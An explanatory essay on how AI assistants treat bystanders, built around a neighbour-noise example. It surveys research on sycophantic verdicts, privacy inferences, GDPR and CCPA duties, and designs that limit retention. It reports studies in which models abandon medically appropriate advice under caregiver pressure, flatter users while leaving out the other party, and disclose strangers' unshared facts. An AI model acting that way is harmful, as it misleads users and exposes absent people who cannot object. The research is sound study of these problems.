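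An assistant rarely has to give a verdict, and it sides with the user more when nobody asks for one. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) gave four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the same dilemmas with and without instructions to assign blame. The models blamed only the narrator in 38.2% of cases with the instructions and in 9.2% without them. Part of the drop came from replies that blamed nobody, but far more verdicts moved towards clearing the narrator than towards blaming them.

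The researchers also retold 2,939 dilemmas in neutral language, in the first or third person, without changing the conflict. This changed 24.3% of the verdicts, while trivial edits such as a different location changed 7.5%. Adding a line meant to sway the models changed 10.8%, not far above the 8.3% that changed when the researchers asked again without any edits. Among the lines meant to shift blame away from the narrator, the most effective said that the other person had done this kind of thing before. Users often write this about their neighbours. When narrators insisted that they had done nothing wrong, the models blamed them slightly more.

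#### When the absent person needs something different

A bystander's needs can also conflict with what the user asks for. Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues (2026), in *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care*, wrote 450 cases in which a caregiver asks an AI advisor about an older parent, a child or an animal. In some versions the caregiver just asked what to do, and in others the caregiver asked for a course of action that was worse according to medical guidelines. The patient never spoke in the conversations, which ran for up to five turns.

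The caregiver's preference made models 10 to 51 percentage points more likely to abandon appropriate advice, depending on the model. Claude Sonnet 5 gave inappropriate advice in its first reply in 7% of the cases it had handled correctly when asked neutrally. The cumulative figure rose to 42% after one follow-up message from the caregiver and 70% after five turns. When the caregiver kept talking without asking for anything in particular, the figure was about 19%. In one case the model offered acid-suppressing medicine for a baby's ordinary spit-up while still listing its objections.

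In 112 of the eldercare cases, the researchers compared a patient who asked for the worse option with an adult child who asked for it on the patient's behalf. The two requests had about the same effect on the models' advice, though a patient's own wish to refuse a treatment is surely a better reason to forgo it than a daughter's wish. The models also often gave advice without asking what the patient wanted.

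Models also fill in missing information about absent people's intentions. *What Did They Mean?* (Yuan, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on ambiguous situations, such as a supervisor who had been cold in two meetings. Only 9 of the 72 replies left the question of intent open. One author coded the replies, using a strict criterion that counted any advice assuming one interpretation as closing the question. The replies date from March 2025, and newer models may behave differently. But the most common failure, which could plausibly occur in any assistant, was to say "maybe" and then recommend an action that made sense only if one interpretation was true.

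#### Getting the other side

In two experiments with 1,604 people, Cheng, Lee and colleagues found that a sycophantic model left participants surer of their own position and less willing to make amends. Its replies were less likely to mention the other person or that person's point of view, yet participants rated them as higher in quality. A company that trains its assistant on user ratings would therefore be rewarding it for leaving the absent person out. Similarly, a participant in *I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?* (2026) who consulted a chatbot before confronting someone reported, "ChatGPT agrees, and I feel more confident."

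An assistant can be warm to its user and still fair to the other person. Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026), in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, rewrote blunt human replies in a more considerate tone and kept the verdict the same in 98% of them. Common measures of sycophancy scored the rewritten replies as more sycophantic, so those measures partly penalise politeness. The both-sides test avoids this problem because it counts only verdicts. Models could also soften their tone without changing their judgement if they first committed to an independent judgement. An assistant could likewise write down its estimate of the neighbour before writing a sympathetic reply to Mara.

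The most direct remedy is to hear from the other person. *ASIDE* (2026) describes a tool that replays a couple's argument as a short scene, then shows each partner the other's notes on it. One couple discovered a misunderstanding in a conflict they had considered settled ten days earlier. Another participant said that when he used AI alone, he had wanted it to "judge who's right". The tool needs both people to take part, which a bystander usually hasn't agreed to do.

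When nobody can ask the other person, the assistant can at least avoid making up an answer. The instructions in *Reducing Conversational Escalation in Large Language Model Dialogue with Nonviolent Communication Constraints* (2026) tell a model to describe observable facts, avoid speculating about other people's motives, and ask when important details are missing. In Mara's case, it would help to ask what the man upstairs complained about and when. If he only complained about midnight parties, that is weak evidence of how he would feel about a drill at 7 a.m.

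## What a model of a bystander costs in privacy

Mara's assistant learned something about one neighbour's mornings from a note in her hallway photo, but the neighbour wrote the note for people walking past. He doesn't know about the photo, and if the assistant misreads the note, he has no way to find out or correct the mistake.

### How a bystander's information gets in

Most of an assistant's information about bystanders comes from the user's own files. An assistant that can read a user's mail, messages and calendar can read what other people wrote to her and what she wrote about them. Her contact list holds the names and numbers of people who never gave them to an AI company, and her group photos show who was with whom.

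Assistants with microphones and cameras collect more information about bystanders. A note-taking assistant records everyone in a meeting, and a voice assistant in a kitchen picks up the voice of whoever is cooking. An assistant with web search can also look up a name and gather what employers, clubs and universities have posted about that person over the years.

Bystanders have no account, so they have no settings page to check and no history to delete. If the assistant wrongly infers that a user works nights, she will probably notice and correct it, but her upstairs neighbor will never see the same mistake about him.

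*When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 58 studies, selected from about 4,000 search results, on what goes wrong when an assistant built for one person involves other people. It identified 118 risk instances, each a traceable case where another person's involvement led to a specific risk. The largest group, with 52 instances, concerned one person's information reaching someone it shouldn't, or supporting conclusions about people who weren't using the assistant.

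Bystanders make up a small part of this research. The reviewers matched each risk with the kinds of people it involved, sometimes several per risk, and only 23 of the 123 matches were indirect. In 15 of those, the person was near a microphone or camera or was exposed to what the assistant said or did. In the other eight, the person appeared in somebody else's data, as most people in Mara's inbox do. The rest were people who shared an assistant or communicated with a user through one.

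Only 32 of the 118 risks had a response that somebody had built or tested. Another 70 had only proposed responses, and 16 had none. Chen, Lu and colleagues warn that their counts describe the literature, not how often these risks occur. Bystanders may be rare in the literature partly because people who don't know they are involved are much harder to recruit than a family that shares an account.

### What one person's phone shows about others

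A *second-hand inference* is a conclusion about a bystander drawn from someone else's data, usually the user's. Minje Kim and Keeheon Lee (2026) describe the resulting harms in *Your Permission Leaks My Data*. As Chen, Lu and colleagues summarise the argument, an agent with access to someone's messages, email, calendar and documents can combine scattered details into sensitive conclusions about people they know. In Mara's building, for example, a neighbour might thank another in the residents' chat for a lift on Tuesday, and a month later ask who has a spare parking permit for the hospital. Neither message says that the neighbour is ill, and Mara may have read neither, but an assistant that reads the whole chat could infer it.

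Radway, Robert and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data*, measured what access to smartphone data reveals. They built an app called PRIVA-SEE, which imitates an advertising company, and paid 465 American adults to install it. The app collected each person's contacts, calendar, current location and ten photos. Two openly available language models drew conclusions from this data, and each participant rated five of those conclusions in the app.

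Of the conclusions, 70.3% concerned the phone's owner, and 23.9% concerned the owner or someone close to them, as in "You or someone close to you has a child with a genetic condition". Smaller shares concerned family or a relationship (9.6%), a child (2.2%) or someone else (0.8%). The categories overlap, so the percentages add up to more than 100%. One participant was uneasy about an accurate conclusion that touched on addiction recovery, because people in her life might not want others to know they were in recovery.

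Participants rated 48.8% of the conclusions completely accurate and 16.7% somewhat accurate, while 30.9% were somewhat or extremely inaccurate. The phone's owner gave these ratings even when the conclusion was about someone else, who had no say. Among the errors that participants explained, 11.9% attributed something true of one person to another. One woman's app inferred that she had a moderately high income, but the income was her husband's. Another participant's app inferred a personal connection to a horse from a photo of the participant's daughter.

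This is weak evidence about how much an assistant could learn about a neighbour if it tried. Radway and colleagues instructed the models to profile the phone's owner, so any conclusions about other people were a by-product. They also had a model pick the five conclusions most likely to be sensitive, specific and accurate, so the percentages don't describe a typical conclusion. A company with more photos, better models and more computing time would probably do better. But an advertiser can use a conclusion about "you or someone close to you", whereas an assistant deciding whether to drill beside a particular bedroom has to know which person it describes.

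Search engines and public web pages can reveal a lot about a person, even without access to a friend's phone. In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had AI agents profile 30 computer scientists who had agreed to take part. They report that the agents built profiles that were over 90% accurate, each in less than ten minutes and for under $3. Agents using the stronger models found roughly 70 to 100 facts about each person. Human experts found about 15, but all of theirs were correct.

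The researchers chose academics because academics leave unusually large public records, so an assistant would find less about most of Mara's neighbours. Still, at $3 each, it could look up all ten for about $30. Little of what it found would help with the booking, because a hundred public facts about a stranger may well not include when he gets up. People also cannot easily erase such a profile. In cases that Chen, Zhang and colleagues examined, tools that combine public information often kept showing people's details, including phone numbers, after the original posts were gone.

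### Why individual consent can't settle it

A *shadow profile* is a record that a company builds about a person from information that other people uploaded. If ten people upload address books containing the same phone number, the company can learn whose number it is and which of those people know one another. The labels people add to their contacts reveal more. Radway and colleagues kept the "organisation" field of each contact because people often use it to record how they met the person, for example by entering the name of a dating app.

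An assistant's notes on Mara's neighbours would be a small shadow profile inside her account. Notes in other people's accounts would normally stay separate unless the company or a fault combined them. Chen, Lu and colleagues describe an application in which two users' separate sessions shared a store of saved data that didn't distinguish between them.

Economists call an effect on someone outside a transaction, such as smoke from a factory, an *externality*. When Mara connects her inbox to an assistant, she gets the convenience, but she and her correspondents both lose some privacy. *IDP-Bench* (Hussain, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) calls this interdependent privacy. The paper's best-known example is Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that obtained data on people who took a survey on Facebook and on their friends, who had not agreed to this.

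Suppose the woman in flat 6 has told eight friends in messages that she works nights, and each friend has a 30% chance of connecting those messages to an assistant. If the friends decide independently, the chance that at least one of them does is

$$1 - 0.7^8 \approx 0.94.$$

She can refuse to use any AI product and still have only a 6% chance of keeping the fact out of them. But requiring everybody's permission would prevent almost everyone from using an assistant to read email. If Mara's inbox holds messages from 500 people and each has a 99% chance of agreeing, the chance that all of them agree is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or less than 1%.

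An assistant can also learn about her when nobody mentions her. Friends tend to resemble one another and relatives share genes, so data about one person is evidence about others. If several of her closest colleagues have calendars full of night shifts, an assistant could guess that she works nights too. The housing agency's survey of 400 strangers similarly changed the assistant's estimate for everyone in Mara's building, and hardly anyone would call that a breach of the neighbours' privacy. So it can't be wrong in general to learn about one person from another's data, and the survey must differ from the residents' chat in some other way.

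### Whether information goes where people expect

In 2004 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed *contextual integrity*, a test of whether information flows as people in that setting expect, regardless of whether it is public or secret. The test describes each flow by five things: the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the kind of information, and the condition under which it passes, such as in confidence or for a particular purpose. For example, a patient expects her doctor to tell a specialist about her illness but not to tell her employer.

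Suppose Mara's neighbour texts to ask for quiet mornings because she is having chemotherapy and sleeps until ten. Mara's assistant reads the text and could use it in several ways.

| What the assistant does | Who learns about the illness | Does it fit the reason she wrote? |
|---|---|---|
| Books 11 a.m. and gives the contractor no reason | Nobody new | Yes |
| Tells the contractor to avoid 7 a.m. because a neighbour has cancer | The contractor | No |
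| Brings it up when Mara asks which residents may fall behind on the building's fees | Nobody new | No |

The last row shows why keeping the information from new recipients isn't enough. Mara already knew about the illness, but her neighbour told her for some reason other than to help her judge who might miss a payment.

*Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of research on privacy in AI agents, cites benchmarks in which agents frequently shared information that was accurate and available to them but inappropriate in the setting.

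Hussain and colleagues wrote 97 short scenarios in which someone is about to share information that concerns several people, such as meeting notes or a group photo, and tested whether language models recognised the other people involved. Six of the eight models recognised more than 90% of the time that the information belonged to more than one person, but five scored below 77% on whether sharing it was appropriate. The correct answer was always "yes" to the first question and "no" to the second, so a model could get full marks by giving the same answer to each question every time. Asking who else the information concerned is a better test because the answer varies, and seven of the eight models scored below 74% on it.

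Those were older open models, the largest with 72 billion parameters. But in *MuPPET*, Ruzzetti, Emde and colleagues (2026) found that even frontier models leak substantially more in conversations with several people than one-to-one tests suggest. Existing defences helped only partly and made the assistants less useful. One reason was that the models lost track of who was who, which an assistant must know before it can apply Nissenbaum's test.

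The test also works only if people share expectations, which they don't always do. Chen, Zhang and colleagues asked 60 people to rate how invasive various kinds of profiling were. The ratings rose as the profiler combined more sources, but participants disagreed about whether looking into someone's public information violates their privacy, with answers ranging from not at all to severely.

The products people worry about can also change their expectations. If everyone gets used to strangers knowing their names, a stranger who knows your name no longer violates an expectation. Nissenbaum therefore starts with a presumption in favor of existing expectations, then asks which values a new practice would serve or harm.

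### Camera glasses

Meta sells Ray-Ban and Oakley glasses with built-in cameras. On 4 June 2026, WIRED reported that the glasses' companion app contained code for an unreleased face-recognition feature, known inside the company as NameTag. Horne (2026) reports in *Meta's smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize* that the feature didn't appear to be switched on, but that Meta had added core parts of it as early as January.

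SmarterArticles' *Meta Built Face Recognition for Smart Glasses* (2026), a blog post about the report, adds that the app was on more than 50 million phones and that the code could turn a face into a numerical signature and compare it with profiles stored on the phone, without notifying the person. Meta described the feature as "purely exploratory". By 8 June it had removed the code, as Quintin and Alajaji (2026) reported in *VICTORY* for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that had campaigned against the feature.

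The feature apparently never ran for users, so the episode shows what a large company had prepared to do, not what happened to anybody. It also shows that public pressure can work within days, at least when a journalist finds the code. The glasses' cameras, however, are in everyday use. A light signals when they are recording, but Horne notes that some people have physically disabled it to film covertly.

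A milder version of the feature would recognise only people the wearer already knows. That seems to fit what people expect, because Mara's neighbours assume she will recognise them in the hallway. It could help someone with poor sight, or remind Mara that the man at the lift works nights. But the software can't tell whether a passer-by is on Mara's list without first measuring his face, so it has to measure everyone who walks past. The harm is probably small if the phone deletes each failed match at once, but the passer-by has to trust the company's claim that it does.

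### How much a considerate assistant needs to know

A developer could reply that an assistant can't be considerate to people it knows nothing about, since figures for groups may not fit them.

Protecting people can require data about them. Chen, Lu and colleagues point out that an assistant has to identify people to keep each person's information separate, which can mean storing more about them. An assistant also has to detect a stranger entering the room before it can change its behaviour in response.

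The reply is right in principle, and for Mara's booking it is possible to work out how much the data is worth. With the housing agency's 20% for each neighbour, booking 7 a.m. is worth 6 points on average. Now suppose the assistant could find out exactly which neighbours mind badly. It would switch to 11 a.m. whenever three or more did and keep 7 a.m. otherwise. With *k* neighbours who mind badly, the early slot is worth 25 − 9.5*k* points, so the average becomes

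$$0.107 \times 25 + 0.268 \times 15.5 + 0.302 \times 6 \approx 8.7,$$

where the three probabilities are for none, one and two neighbours minding badly. Perfect knowledge of all ten people is therefore worth about 2.7 points.

If each neighbour loses *c* points by being investigated, the ten losses come to 5*c* after the welfare weight of 0.5. The investigation is worthwhile only if *c* is below about 0.53, which is roughly half of what a neighbour who hardly minds the drill loses when it wakes him. Many people would mind being investigated more than that, and the risk of a leak adds to the harm. The calculation also favours investigating because it assumes perfect knowledge, whereas participants rated fewer than half of PRIVA-SEE's conclusions completely accurate. All of the benefit goes to the neighbours, since the only effect the knowledge ever has is that Mara loses her early slot.

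Suppose the contractor has to cut the building's electricity for an hour, and one resident may depend on a breathing machine at home. With more at stake, the assistant should try harder to find out, but searching through strangers' lives is still a poor way to do it. The search could miss that resident, while a notice on every door would probably reach them. In Britain, customers who rely on medical equipment can choose to join a Priority Services Register kept by their energy company, and they know who holds the information and what it is for.

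The reply is strongest when the assistant already has the information because a bystander gave it to the user for that purpose. The neighbour having chemotherapy texted Mara so that somebody would take her mornings into account. An assistant that ignored the message to protect her privacy could wake her with a drill at seven. (How long it may keep the message afterwards is partly a legal question.)

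## Legal duties and designs that limit what is kept

Mara can keep her neighbour's text about chemotherapy on her phone for as long as she likes, but the company that runs her assistant has less freedom with the same text, at least in the European Union. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs what organisations do with information about people, and it protects anyone the information concerns, whether or not they are a customer. The neighbour therefore has rights against a company she has never dealt with, although she can't use most of them unless she knows the company has her data.

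### What European law covers

The GDPR applies to personal data, which Article 4 defines as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". The Council of the EU repeats that definition in its text on amending the law. A person is identifiable if somebody is reasonably likely to have the means to work out who they are.

A guess about someone's preferences fits the definition of personal data. In Nowak (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments were the exam candidate's personal data, because the term covers opinions and assessments as well as facts. Article 4 also lists "personal preferences" among the things that profiling can predict. If Mara's assistant concludes that the man opposite has a 90% chance of being badly bothered by the drill, that figure is his personal data even if it is wrong. The housing agency's 20% figure isn't about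 anyone in particular unless the assistant records it next to his name.

Mara herself is probably exempt, because the GDPR doesn't apply to a person's "purely personal or household activity". Courts read this exemption narrowly. In 2014 the Court of Justice held that a Czech homeowner's security camera fell outside it because the camera also filmed the public footpath. *Interdependent Privacy in Smart Homes* (Liu, Acs and Biczók, 2025) discusses a 2021 British case in which a court sided with a woman whose neighbour's cameras had captured images and sound from her property.

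The exemption doesn't extend to the company. Recital 18, part of the law's introductory text, makes clear that the GDPR still applies to companies that "provide the means" for household activities. Such a company can be a *controller*, which decides why and how to use the data, or a *processor*, which handles it on a controller's behalf and owes bystanders much less. Even if Mara is exempt and the company calls itself her processor, it may still have a controller's duties to the neighbours, because its role depends on who actually makes the decisions. A company that chooses which facts its assistant remembers, or trains models on its users' messages, is probably a controller for that purpose.

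Article 14 of the GDPR covers personal data that a controller got from someone other than the person the data is about. The controller must tell that person who the controller is, what data it holds, why, where the data came from and what rights the person has, normally within a month. It doesn't have to if this would be impossible or take disproportionate effort, but it must then protect the person in other ways, such as by publishing the information. Applied strictly, the duty could reduce privacy, because the company would have to identify the man opposite before it could write to him. Article 11 avoids this by not requiring a company to collect extra data just to comply with the GDPR. In practice, he will probably get a general notice on a website he has no reason to visit.

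Article 9 has stricter rules for data that reveals sensitive matters such as health, religion or sexual orientation. Case C-184/20, decided in 2022, concerned a Lithuanian law that required officials' declarations of private interests, including their partners' names, to be published online. The Court held that this was sensitive data, because a reader could deduce a person's sexual orientation from the partner's name. In 2024 it held that online orders for pharmacy medicines are health data, even though the customer is only probably the patient. By the same reasoning, an assistant that infers an illness from messages about hospital parking is handling health data, even if nobody mentioned an illness. A company can use such data only under one of the exceptions in Article 9, such as explicit consent.

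For ordinary data about a bystander, the company would usually rely on *legitimate interests*, a legal basis that requires weighing the company's or user's interests against the bystander's. The bystander can object under Article 21, and the company must then stop unless it can show compelling grounds to continue.

These rules may change. The European Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus in November 2025, and the member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Negotiations can start once the European Parliament also has a position, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, written for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The Commission wanted information to stop counting as personal data for any organisation that couldn't identify the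 person, but the member states rejected that change.

They did accept a new article on AI. noyb's *AI* (2026), a statement by a privacy campaign group, describes it as giving companies an automatic legitimate interest in using personal data to train or run AI, including data about people who were never their customers. White describes the change more neutrally, as clarifying the legal basis for AI training while keeping safeguards. People would keep the right to object, but if noyb is right, their protection would depend almost entirely on that right, and bystanders can't object to a use of their data they have never heard about.

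### California

The California Consumer Privacy Act covers inferences more explicitly, defining personal information to include those a business draws to build a profile of someone's preferences. It protects any California resident, customer or not. But it doesn't require a business to have a legal basis before collecting data. The business mainly has to disclose what it does, answer requests and stop selling the data if someone asks.

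The right to delete covers only information the business collected from the person making the request. If Mara lived in Los Angeles, the man opposite could ask the company what it had inferred about him, but the company could probably refuse to delete it, because the evidence came from Mara's photo.

### What companies tell the people they record

Liu and colleagues read the privacy policies of 20 brands of video doorbell and home camera, which record bystanders every day. All 20 policies told owners what the device collects and how they can control it. Eleven clearly acknowledged that the device may also record other people, five did so partly and four not at all. None fully provided a practical way for bystanders to learn about the recording and object to it, although eight did so partly.

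Policies that mentioned bystanders mostly passed the responsibility to the owner. Google Nest's policy told owners that they, "not Nest", must comply with the law and might need to put up a notice. EZVIZ's policy required owners to guarantee that anyone whose information they submitted had consented. An assistant with a similar policy would require Mara to guarantee the consent of everyone who had ever emailed her.

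These were English-language policies from large camera brands, so they are only indirect evidence about AI assistants. Still, camera companies can warn people more easily, because a sticker by the door can alert everyone who walks past, but there is nowhere to post a similar notice for people who email Mara.

### Keeping figures for places instead of people

Article 5 of the GDPR requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need and to keep it no longer than necessary. The simplest way for an assistant to comply is to hold no data on individual bystanders and use only population figures, such as the 20% from the housing agency's survey. For Mara's booking this loses little, because even perfect knowledge of all ten neighbours was worth only about 2.7 points. But the figures must cover enough people, because if only one person in the building works nights, a statistic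 about its night workers describes him.

An assistant could also use evidence about a person for one decision and then discard it. It would read the note in the hallway, raise its estimate for that flat to 90%, book 11 a.m. and delete the estimate. The GDPR would still apply, because even brief use of data counts as processing. But once deleted, the estimate couldn't leak or come up in another conversation.

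Deleting every copy is difficult. The photo may remain in the conversation log, and a calendar entry such as "11 a.m. because of the man opposite" would keep the conclusion. Chen, Lu and colleagues cite studies of memory shared between several users in which deletion and redaction didn't consistently remove information. Their list of tested responses doesn't include an assistant limited to population figures or one that discards each estimate. A developer could run a basic check by showing an assistant the photo, letting it make the booking, and asking it the next day what it knows about the neighbours.

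### Keeping data on the device

An assistant can also process data on the user's own device and send only what the task requires. Chen, Lu and colleagues describe a tested system for people who work together through mixed-reality headsets. Local software detects the objects in each camera frame and crops the picture, and the user approves the result before it goes to a language model in the cloud. Mara's phone could similarly crop the hallway photo to her own door. The company would then never receive the note, but the assistant couldn't take it into account unless a model on the phone read it before cropping.

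Only the user approves the upload, so the people in the background have no say in it. If nothing leaves the phone, the company may be neither controller nor processor, and the household exemption could cover everything the assistant does. Those people would then lose their legal rights against the company, though they would also need them much less.

### Ignoring other people's voices

Spoken assistants have a similar problem with people talking nearby. Zhan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Protecting Bystander Privacy via Selective Hearing in Audio LLMs*, tested whether models that take sound as input can ignore a bystander. Their method leaves the bystander's speech in the audio and trains the model to refuse questions about what the bystander said.

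The test used 200 recordings, each with a main speaker and one bystander. Pairs of participants recorded half of them by reading scripts set in places such as a gym or a waiting room, and the researchers mixed the rest from recordings of meetings. Models answered multiple-choice questions about both speakers, always with "I don't know" as an option. They answered once with no restrictions and once with instructions to listen only to the main speaker, which made "I don't know" the right answer to any question about the bystander.

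| System | Correct about the bystander, no restrictions | "I don't know" about the bystander, told to ignore them |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.5% | 59.2% |
| Software that separates the voices first, then GPT-4o | 50.7% | 49.1% |
| Step-Audio-2-mini | 54.7% | 31.5% |
| Step-Audio-2-mini after privacy training | 81.0% | 96.1% |

Separating the voices first did worse than instructing Gemini, probably because some of the bystander's speech got through. Training worked far better and hardly affected the model's answers about the main speaker, but it also made the model better at understanding bystanders. The privacy comes from the model's refusal, so a company that dropped the instruction could use the trained model to eavesdrop more effectively than the original.

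A model that refuses to answer questions about a bystander's speech may still be able to answer them. When Zhan and colleagues removed the "I don't know" option, Step-Audio-2-mini's accuracy on the bystander's speech fell to 28%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, but Qwen-2.5-Omni, which had the same training, still got 55% right. The tests covered only one main speaker at a time, and newer models may follow the instruction better without training.

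CONCORD, a system described in *Listening Alone, Understanding Together* (Srivastava and Jain, 2026), filters speech before transcribing it. It checks each voice against the owner's and transcribes only the owner, so the transcript lacks the other person's words. When it detects an important gap, it requests the missing information from the other person's assistant, which decides what to disclose based on the relationship between the two people. In tests on a set of dialogues, CONCORD found 91.4% of the gaps and correctly withheld private information 97% of the time.

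This works when both people have such assistants, but bystanders usually don't. Suppose a neighbour on the stairs asks Mara not to have any drilling before ten because he works nights, and she replies, "Of course, nothing before ten." Her assistant would record only her reply, which happens to give it all it needs without revealing his job. If she had only nodded, it would have missed the request.

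### Removing names and letting people opt out

Some assistants clean up information before saving it to long-term memory, which Chen, Lu and colleagues list among the responses researchers have implemented. Removing names is the obvious first step, but people can often be identified without them. For example, "The man opposite Mara works nights" identifies the man without naming him.

The GDPR calls replacing names with codes or labels *pseudonymisation*, and the result is still personal data for anyone who can work out who is meant. There has been disagreement over whether it is personal data for a recipient who can't. A June 2026 draft of the amendments, in the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), added a paragraph on passing such data to someone who can identify the person. For an assistant, that recipient could be its own user, who would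 recognise a neighbour even without a name.

Storing a total, such as the building's expected loss, is safer than storing something about one person. The assistant could remember that the neighbours' total expected loss from 7 a.m. drilling is about 61 points before weighting, instead of the 48 estimated from the survey. Anyone who compared the two figures could tell that the assistant had evidence about somebody, but not who it was.

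Bystanders could also get notice and a way to opt out. The proposals that Chen, Lu and colleagues collected include visible signs that an assistant is recording, information about how long it keeps data, and real-time consent. These remain proposals, and an opt-out would require a company to keep data about the people who use it. To avoid building profiles of them, the company has to recognise them whenever they appear in someone else's data, so it needs a list of their names, phone numbers or even measurements of their faces.

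Storing scrambled codes instead of phone numbers helps only a little, because a computer can scramble all ten billion possible ten-digit numbers and look for matches. An opt-out attached to a place needs no list of people. A "no junk mail" sticker, for example, works without anybody recording who lives there. Residents could similarly put up a hallway sign asking assistants not to keep notes about them, though this would work only if developers agreed to respect it.

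### What confidentiality costs

Al-Ratrout, Sharmin and Barmaki (2026), in *Who Is Talking to the Agent?*, measured what an assistant gains from having another person's data and what it reveals. They wrote 40 conversations set in a virtual room, each between two invented people and an AI agent. Each person's profile listed eight characteristics, only four of which came up in conversation. In 120 turns, one person asked the agent about the other.

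When an open-weight model called qwen3.6 had only the asker's profile, 14.5% of its answers mentioned a true characteristic of the person asked about, and 3.3% revealed something that person had never mentioned. With both people's profiles, these shares rose to 56.2% and 45.3%. Every answer that revealed something unmentioned also included a true characteristic, so with both profiles, about four in five of the answers with a true characteristic revealed a fact the person hadn't shared. In one case, a woman called Xenia asked how Astrid liked to spend her time, and the agent told her that Astrid worked long hours on a farm and watched television, neither of which Astrid had mentioned.

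The model never confused the two people. Keeping each person's record separate, which many designs aim for, therefore did nothing to prevent the disclosures.

The researchers then added privacy instructions and asked the questions again. Eighty of the questions concerned characteristics that appeared only in a profile, and about 40 concerned things the person had already said.

| Instruction | Revealed an unmentioned fact | Answered from what the person had said |
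|---|---|---|
| Nothing about privacy | 47.5% | 75.0% |
| Use only what a person has said aloud | 24.4% | 61.5% |
| Profiles are confidential, so say you don't know about anything unsaid | 8.8% | 20.5% |

The strict instruction made the model refuse 22 of 39 questions that it had previously answered from public information. The milder instruction halved disclosures, and its effect on legitimate answers was small enough that it could be due to chance.

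Which instruction is better depends on how much harm a disclosure does. If the two kinds of question are equally common, the milder instruction is better than none as long as the harm from a disclosure is at least 0.6 times the benefit of a legitimate answer. The strict instruction is better than the milder one only if the harm is more than about 2.6 times the benefit. That could easily be true of disclosing a neighbour's illness, but probably not her television habits.

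Withholding the profile prevented disclosure better than either instruction did. The rate with only the asker's profile was 3.3%, no higher than the 5.4% the model reached by lucky guesses with no profiles. This is the strongest evidence here for limiting what information an assistant holds instead of relying on it not to disclose it, but the test was small. The researchers tried the instructions on only one model, used invented people, and had another language model judge the answers. The unmentioned facts also weren't necessarily private. Stronger models might be better at telling public facts from private ones, and Al-Ratrout and colleagues suggest giving the agent an explicit record of what each person has said aloud.

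### The note on the door

The man opposite put up his note to ask for quiet mornings. An assistant that uses it to choose 11 a.m. is doing what he asked, and his interests hardly count against that use. The contractor only needs to find Mara's door, so the assistant should crop the note out of the photo before sending it.

Storing the conclusion is harder to justify. A memory entry such as "flat opposite, noise-sensitive, 90%" would outlast the note, which he may have put up for one week of exams. It could also resurface when Mara asks which of her neighbours are likely to be difficult. But if the assistant forgets everything, it will start from the survey figure next time, book 7 a.m. and wake him. It could instead remember a step to take, such as asking Mara whether there are any notes in the hallway before it books early noisy work. The man could then withdraw the evidence by taking the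 note down.

If the note says he is recovering from surgery, it contains health data. The GDPR has an exception for sensitive data that a person has "manifestly made public", but the Court of Justice reads it narrowly, and a note that only ten households walk past probably doesn't qualify. The assistant can act on the request without recording the reason.

The neighbour having chemotherapy wrote to Mara, not to the company, so the case for leaving her illness out of the assistant's memory is even stronger. The assistant needs to store only "no noise before ten" and a date to ask Mara whether that still applies.

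## Choosing an action on uncertain estimates

So far Mara's assistant has chosen a booking by comparing her gain with the weighted total of her neighbours' expected losses. Other rules can lead to a different booking from the same estimates, and a few need no estimate of anyone's preferences.

### Averages, worst cases and losses

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, compared several rules for a reinforcement learner that shares its surroundings with others. The learner finishes its own task, and the others then act in whatever state it leaves behind. It doesn't know who they are or what they want. It has a list of possible *value functions*, each giving the total reward somebody could expect from a particular state, and a probability for each one. (For a neighbour, those probabilities would come from a prior or a survey.) Leaving out a discount for delay,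 the learner maximises

$$\alpha_1 \times (\text{its own reward}) + \alpha_2 \times F(s'),$$

where *s*′ is the state it leaves behind and *F* scores that state for everybody else. The number *α*₂ does the work of the welfare weight. There are three main versions of *F*:

$$F_{\text{average}} = \sum_V P(V)\,V(s')$$

$$F_{\text{worst}} = \min_{V:\,P(V)>0} V(s')$$

$$F_{\text{losses}} = \sum_V P(V)\,\min\big(V(s'),\,V(s_0)\big)$$

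*V* is one possible value function, *P*(*V*) is its probability, and *s*₀ is the state before the learner started. The worst-case version uses the least favourable value function, however unlikely it is. The losses-only version averages over the value functions but caps each value at its level in *s*₀, so the learner gets no credit for making somebody better off.

In one small grid, several agents want to play with a doll, and they lose a point for each step they walk. A learner that averaged the agents' outcomes left the doll close to most of them. A learner that considered only the worst outcome put it where the longest walk would be as short as possible. A learner that counted only losses left the doll where it was, because moving it would have lengthened one agent's walk.

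In Mara's building, averaging gives a weighted loss of 24 and a booking at 7 a.m. Counting only losses gives the same result, since no neighbour gains from a drill. Assuming the worst case, that all ten mind badly, gives a weighted loss of 100 and a booking at 11 a.m.

Averaging is least reliable for rare, severe harms. Suppose an hour's power cut is worth 30 points to Mara, and each of five flats has a one-in-a-thousand chance of housing somebody who depends on a breathing machine. Nobody has measured how much that person would lose. If the assistant puts the loss at 1,000 points, the weighted total is 5 and the power cut goes ahead, but if it puts the loss at 10,000, the total is 50 and it doesn't.

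The worst-case rule avoids that problem by ignoring probabilities, so it would choose 11 a.m. even if only one person in a million minded early drilling. Its choice also depends heavily on which possibilities the assistant lists. The example assumes that nobody minds drilling at 11 a.m., but a neighbour who works nights might mind it as much as others mind 7 a.m. If the assistant adds that possibility for every flat, the worst case is 100 for both slots, and the rule picks 7 a.m. because of Mara's 30 points.

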